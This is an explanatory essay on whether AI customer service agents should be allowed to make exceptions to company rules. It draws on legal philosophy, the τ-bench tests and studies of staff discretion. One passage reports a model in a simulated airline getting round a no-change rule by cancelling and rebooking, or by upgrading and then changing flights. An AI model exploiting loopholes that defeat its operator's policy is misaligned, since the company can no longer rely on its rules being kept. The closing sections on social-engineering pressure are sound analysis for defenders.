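# Should AI customer service agents be allowed to make exceptions to the rules, as human staff do?

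## Rules, exceptions and discretion in customer service

Shops, banks, airlines and insurers have written customer service policies that set how long a customer has to return a purchase, when a fee applies and who may change a booking. Staff sometimes make exceptions, such as waiving a late fee or accepting a return after the deadline. Some firms allow this, while staff at others do it without permission. Companies now give part of this work to AI agents, which are language models that can talk to customers and act on company systems, for example by issuing refunds. A company that uses one has to decide whether the agent may also make exceptions.

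Suppose a customer buys a coat from a shop with a 30-day return window. She brings it back on day 33, unworn and with the receipt, and explains that she was in hospital when the window closed. The clerk could help her in several different ways, and people tend to call all of them "being flexible".

An exception is a decision to depart from a rule that plainly applies, made because of the facts of one case. Taking the coat back after 33 days is an exception because the policy sets a limit of 30 days. If the policy had instead allowed returns "within a reasonable time", the clerk could have taken the coat back without departing from it. She would have been applying a vague standard, and the hospital stay would have been one of the facts relevant to what was reasonable.

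Whether the clerk may do that depends on her employer. If the shop lets staff accept late returns below a certain price when the reason seems good, she has sanctioned discretion, which is an employer's permission to make exceptions within stated limits. If she has no such permission and takes the coat back anyway, perhaps by keying in an earlier date, she commits unsanctioned rule-breaking, whatever her motive. The customer gets the same refund either way and probably cannot tell the difference.

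Workplace researchers have several names for rule breaking that is well meant but unauthorised. Dahling et al., following Morrison (2006), use "pro-social rule breaking" for deliberate rule breaking in the interest of the organisation or its stakeholders. Breaking rules to improve customer service is one of its three common forms. *Breaking rules yet helpful for all* covers only "pro-customer" rule breaking, where the main intention is to help the customer. In the examples in QUT's *Bending the rules to help customers*, fashion shop staff give refunds without proof of purchase or warn a customer that a garment is badly made.

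The clerk could also escalate the case, which means passing it to a person or system with more authority and leaving the decision to them. Or she could look for a loophole, a course of action that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. If the shop allows exchanges for 60 days and every exchange starts a new return window, she can get around the 30-day return limit without breaking any rule by exchanging the coat for an identical one and refunding the new coat a minute later.

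Language models find loopholes of this kind without being prompted to. In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.5 as the service agent of a simulated airline whose policy did not allow any changes to basic economy bookings. Simulated customers asked for changes anyway. One had had a death in the family, and the model wrote in its reasoning, "This is heartbreaking". The model sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted. At other times it upgraded the customer to a higher cabin class and then changed the flights. The policy allowed upgrades, and it allowed flight changes in every class except basic economy.

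Anthropic gave conflicting answers on whether this was a loophole or good service. In its technical report on the model, it said the behaviour conflicted with the apparent intent of the policy, but in its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, it called the cabin upgrade an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced this airline, itself used cancelling and rebooking as an example of what an agent should propose to a customer whose basic economy flight it cannot change.

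The policy never states the purpose of the restriction. If the airline wants people who need flexibility to pay for it, a customer who pays for the better cabin has done that, and the agent undermines the rule only by moving her back down afterwards, as the model sometimes did. If the airline wants basic economy bookings to remain unchanged, the workaround defeats the rule with or without that last step. Anthropic found that the behaviour stopped once the policy stated that the aim was to prevent any path to a modification.

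### Why rules misfit some cases

Aristotle thought it was a mistake to blame rule-makers like the shop for bad drafting when a general rule gets a case wrong. All law is universal, he argued in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, but about some things no universal statement is correct. The lawmaker therefore writes a rule that holds for the most part, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. The error lies "in the nature of the thing", since human affairs vary. When the general wording gets a case wrong, the right response is to correct it by asking what the lawmaker would have said had he been present. Aristotle called this correction equity, and compared it to the lead measuring strip that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

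On this account, the clerk in the coat case should ask what whoever wrote the returns policy would have wanted, rather than what would be kind or what would end the conversation soonest. An exception is a mistake, or undeserved, if the company would have refused it had it known the facts. If there was no hospital stay, the clerk's exception was undeserved, however reasonable it was for her to believe the story.

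Aristotle's equitable person "tends to take less than his share" even with the law on his side, like a shopkeeper who bears the loss when he accepts a coat returned after the deadline. A clerk or AI agent who does the same gives up the company's share, not their own, so permission matters more in customer service than it does in Aristotle's text.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation that stands in for some background justification. The minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, stands in for the aim that only responsible people should drive. Because age tracks responsibility imperfectly, the rule is over-inclusive (it keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road) and under-inclusive (it lets some reckless adults onto it). The return window works the same way. Its purpose is presumably to get stock back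 while the shop can still sell it and to stop people from borrowing clothes for a season. The ban on late returns is over-inclusive when it blocks the return of an unworn coat on day 33, and under-inclusive when it allows the return on day 29 of a coat that somebody has worn to work for a month.

Schauer describes three ways a decision-maker can respond to this. In particularistic decision-making, the decision-maker treats the rule as a rule of thumb and drops it whenever following it would not serve its purpose. In rule-based decision-making, the generalisation is "entrenched", meaning that it is a reason to act even where it produces the wrong result. Rule-sensitive particularism falls between the two. The decision-maker still looks for the best result in each case, but counts the value of having a rule among the things to weigh. A clerk working this way would consider both the hospital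 stay and the next customer in the queue, who has just heard that 30 days can mean 33. Staff who are given discretion are usually expected to work in something like this way, treating the policy as a serious but not conclusive reason.

Schauer also notices an asymmetry. Letting a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant despite a "No dogs allowed" sign seems a smaller assertion of authority than using the same sign to keep out a bear. The asymmetry is strong in customer service. Customers rarely complain when a clerk relaxes a rule for them, but they would argue with a clerk who refused the day-29 coat because it looked worn, when the policy mentions only the date. Nearly all the exceptions at issue with AI agents are of the guide-dog sort, where the agent gives more than the policy allows.

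None of this proves that the clerk should take back the coat. Any useful rule will be wrong about some cases, and a firm may prefer a known number of wrong refusals to an unknown number of wrong refunds. A fixed number of days is also easier to apply than a standard. Schauer treats rules mainly as devices for allocating power. A shop that sets a 30-day limit keeps the decision at head office, and letting clerks make exceptions gives them some of that power.

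### What kind of discretion staff have

"Discretion" can mean quite different amounts of freedom. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin illustrated this with a sergeant choosing men for a patrol. If the sergeant is ordered to take his five most experienced men, he has discretion in a weak sense, because he must use judgement to apply the standard he was given. If he is ordered to take any five men he likes, he has discretion in the strong sense, because the order contains no standard for choosing. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Dworkin point out that others can still criticise his choice, but only by standards that come from outside the order.

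Service staff usually have weak discretion. A manager who tells them to "use your judgement" on late returns expects them to favour good reasons over bad ones and loyal customers over obvious abusers, and would object if a clerk refunded only the customers she liked. Some staff also have strong discretion over small things. For example, a hotel may let its receptionists give away a few free drinks a night, limiting the number but setting no standard for who gets them.

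Dworkin also described a second weak sense, in which an official has discretion because nobody will review or reverse the decision. The shop clerk has discretion in this sense, since head office is unlikely to ask for the money back once the clerk has refunded the coat. But a final decision can still be wrong by the standard that was supposed to govern it, and Dworkin accused some legal theorists of confusing finality with correctness. A company could make the same mistake with an AI agent by assuming that every refund nobody reversed was right.

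*Organizational Determinants of Service Employees Exercise of Routine, Creative, and Deviant Discretion* (Kelley et al., 1996) examines what leads bank and insurance staff to use each of the three kinds of discretion in its title. "Deviant discretion" is close to what the coat example calls unsanctioned rule-breaking. The phrase "staff use discretion" can therefore describe a clerk ignoring her instructions as well as one doing her job.

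### How an AI customer agent works

An AI customer service agent has four main parts: a language model, the company's policy, a set of tools, and a way to pass the customer to a human. The model reads the conversation so far and outputs either a message to the customer or a request to use a tool. The developer puts the policy in the system prompt, a block of instructions the model receives before the customer's first message. The tools are small programs that connect the model to company systems. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides them into tools that fetch data, tools that take actions such as updating a record, and other agents that the first agent can call on, such as a "refund agent".

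In the simulated shop of Yao and colleagues, an agent handling a return must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, even if she has already supplied a user ID. It then looks up the order with a read tool and checks that the order has arrived. It lists the details of the return and calls the return tool only after the customer explicitly agrees. The call includes the order number, the items and the payment method for the refund, and it changes the order's status to "return requested". The agent knows only what the customer types and what the read tools return, whereas a clerk who sees her might also notice that she is wearing a hospital wristband.

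A company can build a rule into the code of the agent's tools or state it only in the agent's instructions. The agent can make an exception, sanctioned or not, only to the second kind of rule. If it tries to exchange an order that has not arrived, for example, the tool returns an error and the exchange does not go through. The simulated airline also restricts who may cancel a flight, but the cancellation tool does not check those restrictions. The agent's instructions require it to check them itself before calling the tool. If it decides to cancel anyway, the flight is cancelled.

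The rules for involving a person also vary. Under the airline's policy, the agent must deny any request that is against the policy, and must transfer the customer to a person "if and only if" the request falls outside the scope of its actions. If a shop copied these rules, its agent would refuse the day-33 customer's return without transferring her, because the agent can process returns but the policy forbids this one. Other designs are looser. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports OpenAI's advice that agents hand high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to humans. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Guardrails and human review*, describes a lighter arrangement in which the model can decide that an order needs cancelling, but the program pauses until a person approves or rejects that one action.

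The airline's policy lets the agent offer a certificate "as a gesture" if a flight is cancelled and the customer complains and asks for compensation. The certificate is worth $100 for each passenger, and the customer must have silver or gold membership, travel insurance or a business-class ticket. For a delay the amount is $50, and the agent must first change or cancel the booking as the customer wishes. This is closer to a rule than to discretion, because the policy fixes who qualifies and how much they get. A regular member in economy without insurance gets nothing, whatever the circumstances.

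That airline and that shop belong to τ-bench, a family of tests from Sierra, a company that builds AI customer agents. In each task, a second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see, and at the end a program compares the company's database with the one correct result. Yao and colleagues also proposed a measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. It is a harsh measure, since an agent with a 90% chance of success in each independent attempt has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all of eight. Sierra's second version, *τ²-Bench* (June 2025), added telephone support, where the customer has to carry out some of the steps. The third, *τ³-Bench* (March 2026), added a bank whose rules are spread across 698 documents. The best model at the time completed about 25% of the banking tasks. By the start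 of December 2026, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* was 51.3%.

High scores on these tests are evidence that a model follows a policy, but they show very little about whether it would make good exceptions, because the tests leave no room for any. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes every task in the second version as requiring the agent either to refuse or to carry out the correct change. The researchers who wrote the original tasks revised the customers' scripts until only one outcome was possible, so an agent that took back a coat on day 33 would fail. Some answer keys have also been wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline test reports known faults in 24 of its 50 tasks. According to Princeton's notes on the cleaned-up version, the "correct" answer in some of these was to cancel a flight that the policy forbade cancelling, so an agent that followed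 the policy lost the point.

### What the rules protect

In the example so far, wrongly waiving the rule costs the shop at most the price of a coat. Many service rules, such as return windows, late fees and change fees, also protect the company's money, and a company that wrongly waives one loses a sum it can count, budget for and often recover elsewhere. Wrongly enforcing the rule does modest harm too, since the customer keeps a coat she does not want and the shop may lose her business. A firm can reasonably accept more of one error to reduce the other.

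Rules that protect identity are different, even though the requests sound much the same. The woman from the hospital might also have lost access to her email and ask the agent to skip the identity check. Her story is just as sad, but if it is false, the agent has given her access to a stranger's account. That harms a customer who took no part in the conversation and may not learn of it for weeks. A wrong refusal mostly delays the real owner while she proves who she is some other way. The simulated shop's policy reflects this difference. It lets the agent verify a customer by name and postcode instead of email, but does not let the agent waive the check.

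Breaking a safety rule can injure someone, and a refund cannot reverse an injury. An airline agent who lets a hurried passenger pack a forbidden battery puts everyone else on the flight at risk. Rules that protect legal rights raise a further problem because the company did not write them. If the law gives a customer a refund for a faulty coat, a clerk cannot make an "exception" and withhold it. Nor can head office decide what the lawmaker would have said, which was Aristotle's question, as it could for the company's own rules.

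Classifying a rule can take some care. The simulated shop allows a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Besides keeping the accounts simple, this rule probably stops a thief from buying with a stolen card and collecting the refund on his own. A customer who wants the refund for a coat sent to a new card is therefore asking for a riskier exception than one who wants to return the same coat three days late, even though the amount is the same.

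### The argument for AI discretion

The argument for letting an AI customer service agent take back the coat applies to rules that protect money. It rests on several claims that could each be wrong separately, some with worse consequences than others. If a model judges honest cases well but is too easily fooled, a low cap on each refund might still make the arrangement workable. If it cannot tell a good reason from a bad one, a cap only limits how much the company wastes, and passing the case to a person looks better. The full argument is as follows.

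1. Exceptions help. When human staff may depart from a rule in cases it misfits, customers and the company do better, after counting the cost, than they would if staff applied the rule every time.
2. They still help when a machine grants them. Whatever a customer values in the clerk's decision to take the coat back, enough of it survives when the decision comes from software.
3. A model can pick the right cases. From a conversation and a customer's records, it can tell the day-33 return that the shop would want to accept from the one it would not, and do so consistently.
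4. A model can withstand manipulation. It grants few undeserved exceptions even to people who practise social engineering, which means getting someone to break a rule by deceiving or pressing them, without breaking into any system.
5. The company can limit the agent's authority so that mistakes stay affordable and someone answers for them.
6. Therefore companies should give AI customer agents bounded exception authority: sanctioned discretion with fixed limits on kind, amount and frequency that the agent cannot change.

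## What happens when human staff may make exceptions

The argument for AI discretion starts from the claim that exceptions help when human staff make them. Poor results from human staff would weaken the argument without refuting it, because a model might judge cases better than people do. But a company that wants its AI agent to act like a good clerk should know how much a good clerk's exceptions help.

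Managers have long disagreed about how much discretion to give staff. In many markets, headquarters sets list prices and lets local salespeople negotiate individual deals (Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin, 2015, *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*). Companies usually do this because local salespeople know things headquarters does not, such as how eager a customer is. The usual worry is that less skilled salespeople will discount too much to close a sale. In a 1977 survey of medical supply companies cited in the paper, 29% fixed their prices, 48% let staff negotiate within limits and 23% set no limits.

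Another hope in customer service is that solving a problem generously wins the customer over. *Service Recovery Paradox* (de Matos, Henrique and Rossi, 2007) quotes a much-cited 1990 article in which Hart, Heskett and Sasser claim that a good recovery can "create more goodwill than if things had gone smoothly in the first place". If so, a company misses an opportunity when its clerks have to recite the policy instead of fixing the problem on the spot.

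### The value of compensation and the value of discretion

When a clerk accepts a coat returned after the deadline, the customer gets a refund, and she gets it because someone judged that her case deserved it. People can easily credit that judgement with benefits that come from the refund. The shop could have paid the same refund under a more generous rule, without anyone judging her case.

Suppose the shop gets 100 late returns a month. In 60 of them the shop would want to accept the return if it knew all the facts, because the customer's goodwill is worth $20 more than the refund costs. In the other 40 an exception would be undeserved and would lose the shop $25. If the clerks refuse everyone, the shop gains and loses nothing. If the shop drops the deadline and accepts everyone, it gains $1,200 and loses $1,000, for a net gain of $200. (This ignores the people who would start returning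 things late once they heard.) If the clerks decide case by case, and accept 48 of the 60 good cases and 12 of the 40 bad ones, the shop gains $660. Of that, $200 is the value of compensation, which a rule could have delivered, and the other $460 is the value of discretion.

Now suppose the clerks are lenient and accept nine in ten of both kinds. They earn the shop $180. That beats refusing everyone, so a researcher who compared the two would conclude that discretion pays. But the shop would earn slightly more if it abolished the deadline and gave the clerks no discretion.

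More generally, let q be the share of requests that deserve an exception, g the gain from granting a deserved one and c the loss from granting an undeserved one. If staff grant a fraction h of the deserved requests and a fraction f of the undeserved ones, their decisions are worth hqg − f(1 − q)c per request. The value of discretion is that amount minus the value of the better blanket rule, either refusing everyone (worth zero) or accepting everyone (worth qg − (1 − q)c). Discretion is worth most when staff can tell the cases apart, with h high and f low, and no simple rule can separate them.

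### What compensation buys

Research on complaints has mostly been about compensation and manners. *A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint Handling and Customer Responses* (Gelbrich and Roschk, 2011) combined earlier studies to test a single chain of causes. In the chain, a company responds to a complaint with compensation, considerate staff or a quick and easy procedure, which affects how fair the customer finds the outcome, the treatment and the procedure. Those views affect her satisfaction, which affects whether she means to stay loyal and recommend the company.

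A fair outcome mattered most for customers' satisfaction with how the company had handled that complaint. But their loyalty depended mainly on their satisfaction with the company as a whole, which fair treatment affected slightly more than a fair outcome did. So a clerk who kindly refuses to refund the coat, and explains why, may keep more of the customer's goodwill than you would expect.

Discretion hardly appears in this chain. The closest thing is flexibility, which is one part of a fair procedure, along with speed and easy access. Even the effect of money is hard to isolate, because Gelbrich and Roschk count an apology as compensation. People also complain when a company has let them down, but the shop sold this customer a perfectly good coat and she missed the deadline, so taking it back would be a favour rather than making up for a mistake. A favour might impress her more, because she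 had no right to it, or less, because she was never angry. We can't tell which from research on complaints.

The "service recovery paradox", a testable form of Hart and colleagues' idea, is that customers end up more satisfied after a failure and an excellent recovery than if nothing had gone wrong. De Matos and colleagues reviewed 333 articles and dissertations on service failure and recovery and found 21 that tested the paradox. On average, it held for satisfaction, but there was no statistically significant effect on customers' intention to buy again, their willingness to recommend the firm or their view of its image.

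This result is too weak to support the management slogan, but it does not make recovery pointless, because it compares recovered customers with those who never had a problem. Customers whose problems the company ignores are presumably worse off than either group. The paradox also seems to require favourable conditions. In role-play experiments with business students, Magnini, Ford and colleagues (2007) found it most likely when the failure was mild and was the customer's first with that firm. De Matos and colleagues add that few dissatisfied customers complain and few recoveries really satisfy them, so researchers struggle to find enough suitable people to study.

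The gap between customers' satisfaction and their buying matters for exceptions because an exception costs the company money that it needs to earn back. A company can always make customers more satisfied by spending money on them. Christian Terwiesch, a professor at Wharton, told Knowledge at Wharton that he could make anyone "the happiest customer" with champagne and a back massage, at a price.

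Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, measured spending directly. In 2017 they ran an experiment on 1.5 million Uber riders in six large American markets. Each rider had taken a trip that was among the latest 5% in its city, which usually meant 10 to 15 minutes longer than the app had estimated. An hour after the trip, Uber emailed seven groups of riders one of three apologies, a $5 coupon, or both, while an eighth group received nothing. The researchers then tracked each rider's spending for 84 days.

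Over the next week, riders who received the coupon without an apology spent about 1.5% more than riders who received nothing, after subtracting the value of the coupons they used. An apology without a coupon had no significant effect and, if anything, did harm over the longer run, especially when Uber had promised to do better. A very late trip cuts a rider's later spending by an estimated 5 to 10%, so the coupon won back perhaps a sixth to a third of the loss.

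That gain is smaller than it sounds. In the raw averages, the control group took $46.60 worth of rides in the week, and riders who got only the coupon took 62 cents' worth more. Promotions covered about half of the difference. The rest was new spending by riders, but it was not profit, since drivers' pay comes out of the fares. After the first week, the effect of the coupon alone was hard to distinguish from zero, although riders who got a coupon with certain apologies were still spending about 1% more at eight weeks.

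A program at Uber applied a threshold and emailed the $5 coupons, without anyone deciding that a particular rider deserved one. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the value of compensation, but not about the value of a person's choice to give it. It also shows how much of the apparent benefit of judgement a rule can capture. In a separate test on about 27,000 riders, $5 coupons sent at random times did significantly worse than those sent after a late trip, though the comparison is rough because the two coupons had different terms. Giving the money to the right people at the right time evidently matters, but in this case a rule could easily identify them by how many minutes late their trips were.

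The experiment gives little reason to think a personal gesture would have done better, but it was a poor test of one. Riders opened only about 30% of the emails, and a stock apology from a marketing department is much less personal than a clerk listening to a customer's story about a hospital. Halperin and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment on an auction website in which a plain apology worked better than money. But the seller offered the money in exchange for a better rating, so customers may have seen it as a bribe.

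Some riders had a second and a third late trip during the experiment. A second apology with a coupon had no measurable benefit, and a third reduced spending compared with riders who had received only two. The researchers explain that customers hear an apology as a promise and hold the firm to it. A customer whose late return is accepted once might likewise expect the next to be accepted, but the comparison is loose because the riders were reacting to repeated failures by Uber rather than repeated generosity.

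### When staff know more than head office

Finding the value of discretion itself requires cases where staff could depart from a centrally set decision and somebody measured the results. Car lending is a good example. A buyer at an American dealership usually arranges the loan there too. The lender quotes the dealer an interest rate, and the dealer negotiates the customer's rate within limits. Phillips and colleagues studied a lender that capped the mark-up at two percentage points, using records of 2.1 million approved applications, 69% of which became loans. Where no car maker was subsidising the rate, dealers changed it 60% of the time, and raised it about twice as often as they lowered it.

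The researchers had no experiment, so they had to estimate what would have happened at other rates. A good negotiator quotes high rates to eager buyers, who accept them, and this makes customers look indifferent to price in the data. To correct for this, the researchers predicted each rate from the facts on the application and the rates on similar loans in other regions. They treated the difference between the predicted and actual rates as the dealer's own contribution. With this correction, customers' estimated sensitivity to price was two to four times as high. Data from an online lender whose staff had no discretion showed no such distortion, which supports the method.

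With the corrected estimates, they calculated that the lender would have earned about 9 to 11% less if every customer had paid a fixed rate of the kind it was already setting, with no adjustment by dealers. They then calculated the most profitable rate for each customer using only what head office knew, and found that those rates would have raised profit by about 20% over what the lender and its dealers had achieved together. Letting dealers adjust those rates would have added only another 0.65 percentage points.

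So discretion was valuable mainly because it made up for poor central prices. Phillips told Columbia Business School that once a firm uses data to set its prices well, "the added value of negotiation is much more limited". In the coat shop example, a better returns policy would have produced most of the $460 that seemed to come from the clerks' discretion.

The results by type of borrower are even less encouraging for discretion over refunds. Nearly all the gain in profit came from the safest borrowers, whose rates the dealers raised by 14% on average. Among the two riskiest groups, where dealers mostly gave discounts, their changes increased profit by about 3.5% in one and reduced it by about 2% in the other. The dealers added profit mainly by spotting people who would pay more. An agent who waives a fee or accepts a late return only gives money away, and the dealers did not do especially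 well when they gave discounts. Higher profit from higher interest rates also doesn't show that customers benefited.

The dealers also had their own interests, because they kept the mark-up. Jiang, Wei and colleagues studied several banks that took this discretion away, to protect borrowers from possible discrimination, and paid dealers a fixed percentage of each loan instead. Interest rates then fell for borrowers with poor credit and rose for those with good credit. The banks lost market share among borrowers with poor credit and gained it among the others, although lower rates normally attract customers. The most likely explanation is that dealers steered borrowers towards whichever lender paid the dealer more. Any estimate of what a company earns by giving staff discretion therefore depends on how it pays them.

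Comparisons between whole companies do not settle much. Phillips and colleagues list three. Among 108 medical equipment suppliers, those that gave their salespeople the most freedom over price had the lowest sales and profits. Among 181 German engineering firms, more freedom went with better performance, particularly in uncertain markets and where salespeople knew much more than their managers. In a survey of 124 German firms that sell to other businesses, a moderate amount of freedom went with the highest profits. All three are correlations, and a firm may well give discounts because it is already in trouble.

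The best experimental evidence in favour of discretion comes from government purchasing. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment, run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, on 600 procurement officers, who buy supplies for public offices. Monitors normally check these purchases before they go through. The researchers shifted authority from the monitors to the officers and separately tried financial incentives. Greater autonomy alone cut the prices the officers paid by 9%, with no loss of quality.

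That is a large effect, and it came from a field experiment in which the researchers changed who had the authority. But the officers were freed from a supervisor's control, which is different from making exceptions to a rule, as the clerk does. The nearest equivalent in a shop is a clerk who may accept a late return herself instead of sending it to a manager who takes a week to reply. The experiment suggests that requiring such approvals can cost more than it saves, but it doesn't show whether the clerk's decisions are better than the 30-day rule.

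VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, recommends combining autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase. It also says that giving officers more freedom might, over time, attract more dishonest people to the job. The experiment could not detect this because it studied officers who were already in post. A firm that advertised generous refund powers might attract dishonest recruits in the same way.

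### When staff judge worse than the rule

In hiring, managers who made more exceptions got worse results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that had begun using an online test to recruit for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. Hiring a yellow applicant over a green one counted as an exception.

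The firms cared a lot about how long people stayed, because half of new workers left within about 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%. Hoffman and colleagues had data on 91,000 hires that 445 managers made after the test was introduced. These managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Among managers at the same location who faced similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation (roughly ten percentage points) above average hired people who left 6 to 7% sooner. Locations that made more exceptions also benefited less from the test's introduction.

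Their explanation uses a small model that applies equally well to refunds. A manager who is choosing an applicant maximises

(1 − k)a + kb

where a is what the applicant is worth to the firm and b is whatever else attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken confidence in his own interviews. The weight k runs from 0, for a manager who wants only what the firm wants, to 1, for a manager who ignores the firm's interest. The manager sees b clearly but gets only a noisy impression of a. Managers make more exceptions when that impression is more accurate, which is good for the firm, and also when k is higher, which is bad for it. The number of exceptions therefore reveals nothing about their quality. But if the managers who make many exceptions also get worse results, bias or error must account for a good part of the exceptions.

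For the clerk, a is what accepting the coat is worth to the shop, and b might be sympathy, dislike of an argument or the wish to go on her break. None of these motives is shameful. Sympathy will often lead her to make the exceptions the shop would want, but it will also lead her to make them for customers who tell a story well.

Hoffman and colleagues did not assign discretion at random, so other explanations are possible. For example, they could not see job offers, so if every green applicant had turned the job down, hiring a yellow one would have wrongly looked like an exception. The result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. They also checked whether managers were accepting shorter stays in return for better work. Among the 62,000 workers whose output they could measure, they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired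 more productive people.

The most direct check compares applicants whom managers passed over at first and hired later with the applicants hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. They also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate was noisy. If the managers' exceptions had reflected real insight, the people they picked first should have stayed longer.

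These results don't show that the firms should have banned exceptions. Managers who made many exceptions did worse than managers who made few, but those few may have been useful. Hoffman and colleagues suggest setting limits for the managers who overrule the test most, or giving them more feedback about how their hires turn out. They also note that discretion may be more useful in hiring for skilled jobs, where a test captures less of what matters.

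In a shop, the b term can also be a friend. When staff give friends or relatives free or discounted goods at the firm's expense, retailers call it sweethearting. Someone who gets a refund from her cousin after 90 days is likely to be very satisfied, to come back and to recommend the shop. A company that judged its exceptions by customer surveys would therefore count its worst ones among its best. (An AI agent has no cousins, although strangers can also talk their way into exceptions.)

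Well-meant rule-breaking is harder to judge. Dahling et al. take their definition of pro-social rule breaking from Morrison (2006). It concerns the employee's motive, and f can be high even when the motive is good. The clerk who enters an earlier date for the hospital patient may be doing what head office would have wanted, or she may be wrong about what it would have wanted.

Either way, the shop's data now falsely show an on-time return, just as they would if she had done it for her cousin. If fifty clerks do this every week, head office will believe that the 30-day window suits nearly everyone and will have no reason to change it. Staff who have permission to accept a late return can record it as late, which seems to me the strongest practical reason for a firm to allow some discretion even if it doubts its clerks' judgement.

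### From loans, purchasing and hiring to refunds

The feedback a service clerk gets is closer to the hiring manager's than to the car dealer's. The dealer learns within minutes whether the customer accepts the rate, and a bad guess costs him money. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to notice their mistakes. A clerk who accepts the coat rarely finds out whether there was a hospital stay or whether the customer ever shopped there again, but she does see the customer's relief. Years of such feedback may make a clerk more confident without making her more accurate.

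Clerks do have local knowledge. They can see that the coat is unworn, and they can ask a question and watch how the customer answers. The hiring managers had local knowledge too, from interviews and résumés, but on average the ones who relied on it most did worse. To make a good exception, staff need to know something the rule leaves out, but that knowledge alone is not enough.

Whether exceptions help also depends on how good the rule is. The hiring managers were overruling a test that a specialist firm had built from data on how earlier workers had turned out. A 30-day return window is seldom so carefully designed, and the shop may have copied it from a competitor. The cruder the rule, the easier it is for a clerk to improve on it, and the car-loan results suggest that the same is true for head office. If many of the exceptions that clerks record involve hospital stays, the shop can extend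 the deadline for customers who were in hospital, so that those returns no longer need an exception.

Some cases would remain because, as Aristotle argued, no list of provisions covers everything, and there will always be customers whose reasons nobody anticipated. Discretion is probably most valuable in these cases, but it is also hardest to evaluate there because they are few and unlike each other. The studies of loans and hiring, by contrast, covered hundreds of thousands of similar decisions, which is why a central rule could work well and be compared with human discretion.

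None of these researchers randomly gave some service staff the power to make exceptions on refunds and withheld it from others. A large contact centre could do this with three randomly assigned groups of staff: one that applies the existing rule, one that applies a more generous rule without using judgement, and one that may make exceptions up to a limit. Comparing the first two groups would show the value of compensation, and comparing the last two would show the value of discretion, provided those two gave away about the same amount of money.

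Measuring the effect on later spending would take a lot of customers. Even with more than 180,000 riders in its control group alone, Uber could barely distinguish an effect of 1.5% from chance. A shop with a few thousand late returns a year could not detect an effect that small. But it could find out much sooner how often its clerks' exceptions were undeserved. Checking the facts behind 400 randomly chosen exceptions would give the share to within about five percentage points.

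## How discretion lets deceivers past human staff

A company can check a sample of past exceptions to see how often its staff have been wrong, but they may be wrong more often next year because some requests are designed to look deserving. An honest customer's reason for a late return, such as a hospital stay, does not depend on the returns policy. People who practise social engineering, however, look for whatever story currently works and reuse it.

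### When the caller fails the check

Suppose the coat shop also has online accounts, which hold customers' saved cards and gift-card balances. A customer who has lost access to her email phones for help getting into her account. The clerk asks for the date of her last order, and she gets it wrong. The shop lets clerks use their judgement in such cases because it does not want to lock out real customers who forget such details.

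An impostor who calls about the same account also gets the date wrong, and the permission that lets the clerk help the owner lets her help the impostor too. The permission applies only after a caller has failed the check, which was how the shop told the two apart. The clerk then has little to go on except the caller's story and manner, both of which the caller controls. This makes the caller harder to judge than the coat, which she could at least inspect for wear.

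Most people who fail an identity check are honest, which makes the problem hard to notice. Suppose 1,000 people ask to get back into an account and ten of them are impostors. If one in ten of the real owners and nine in ten of the impostors fail the check, clerks must decide whether to believe 99 owners and 9 impostors. A clerk who believes all of them will be right eleven times out of twelve, and she will learn from experience, correctly, that people who fail the check are usually telling the truth.

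Suppose 99 owners and 9 impostors ask a clerk for help. If helping an owner is worth $20 to the shop and letting in an impostor costs it $5,000, a clerk who believed all of them would earn the shop $1,980 and lose it $45,000. Even a clerk who helped every owner would have to turn away more than 95% of the impostors for the shop to break even.

The impostor can also ring again. If one clerk in five would believe him, and he tries ten different clerks, he has about an 89% chance of reaching at least one who does. How well the average clerk judges matters less here than it does for late returns, because a persistent caller only needs to reach the most lenient person on the shift.

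### Why pressure works

Urgency makes a check look harmful. When a caller says his flight leaves in forty minutes, the clerk has to weigh a certain delay against a fraud that probably isn't happening. He also gives her a reason not to put him on hold and ask a colleague. The pressure is greater if the contact centre judges its staff by how quickly they finish calls.

Appeals to sympathy work because the clerk hears from only one of the people affected. She can tell that the caller is upset, and if she refuses him she has to listen to his distress. If he is an impostor, the person she harms by agreeing doesn't know the call is taking place. As with late returns, the clerk may never find out that she was wrong, because an impostor who gets what he wants ends the call as politely as a real customer would.

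Claimed authority works partly because staff are used to obeying real authority. In a well-known experiment that the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues reported in 1966, a stranger who said he was a doctor rang 22 hospital nurses and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on a medicine's label. Hospital rules did not allow orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the dose before the researchers stopped them. (The medicine was harmless.)

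The result depends on the circumstances. When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977, the nurses knew the drug and were free to talk to their colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. A clerk who can ask a colleague is probably much harder to pressure, which is one reason deceivers like to combine a claim of authority with a deadline.

### Fifty calls to phone companies

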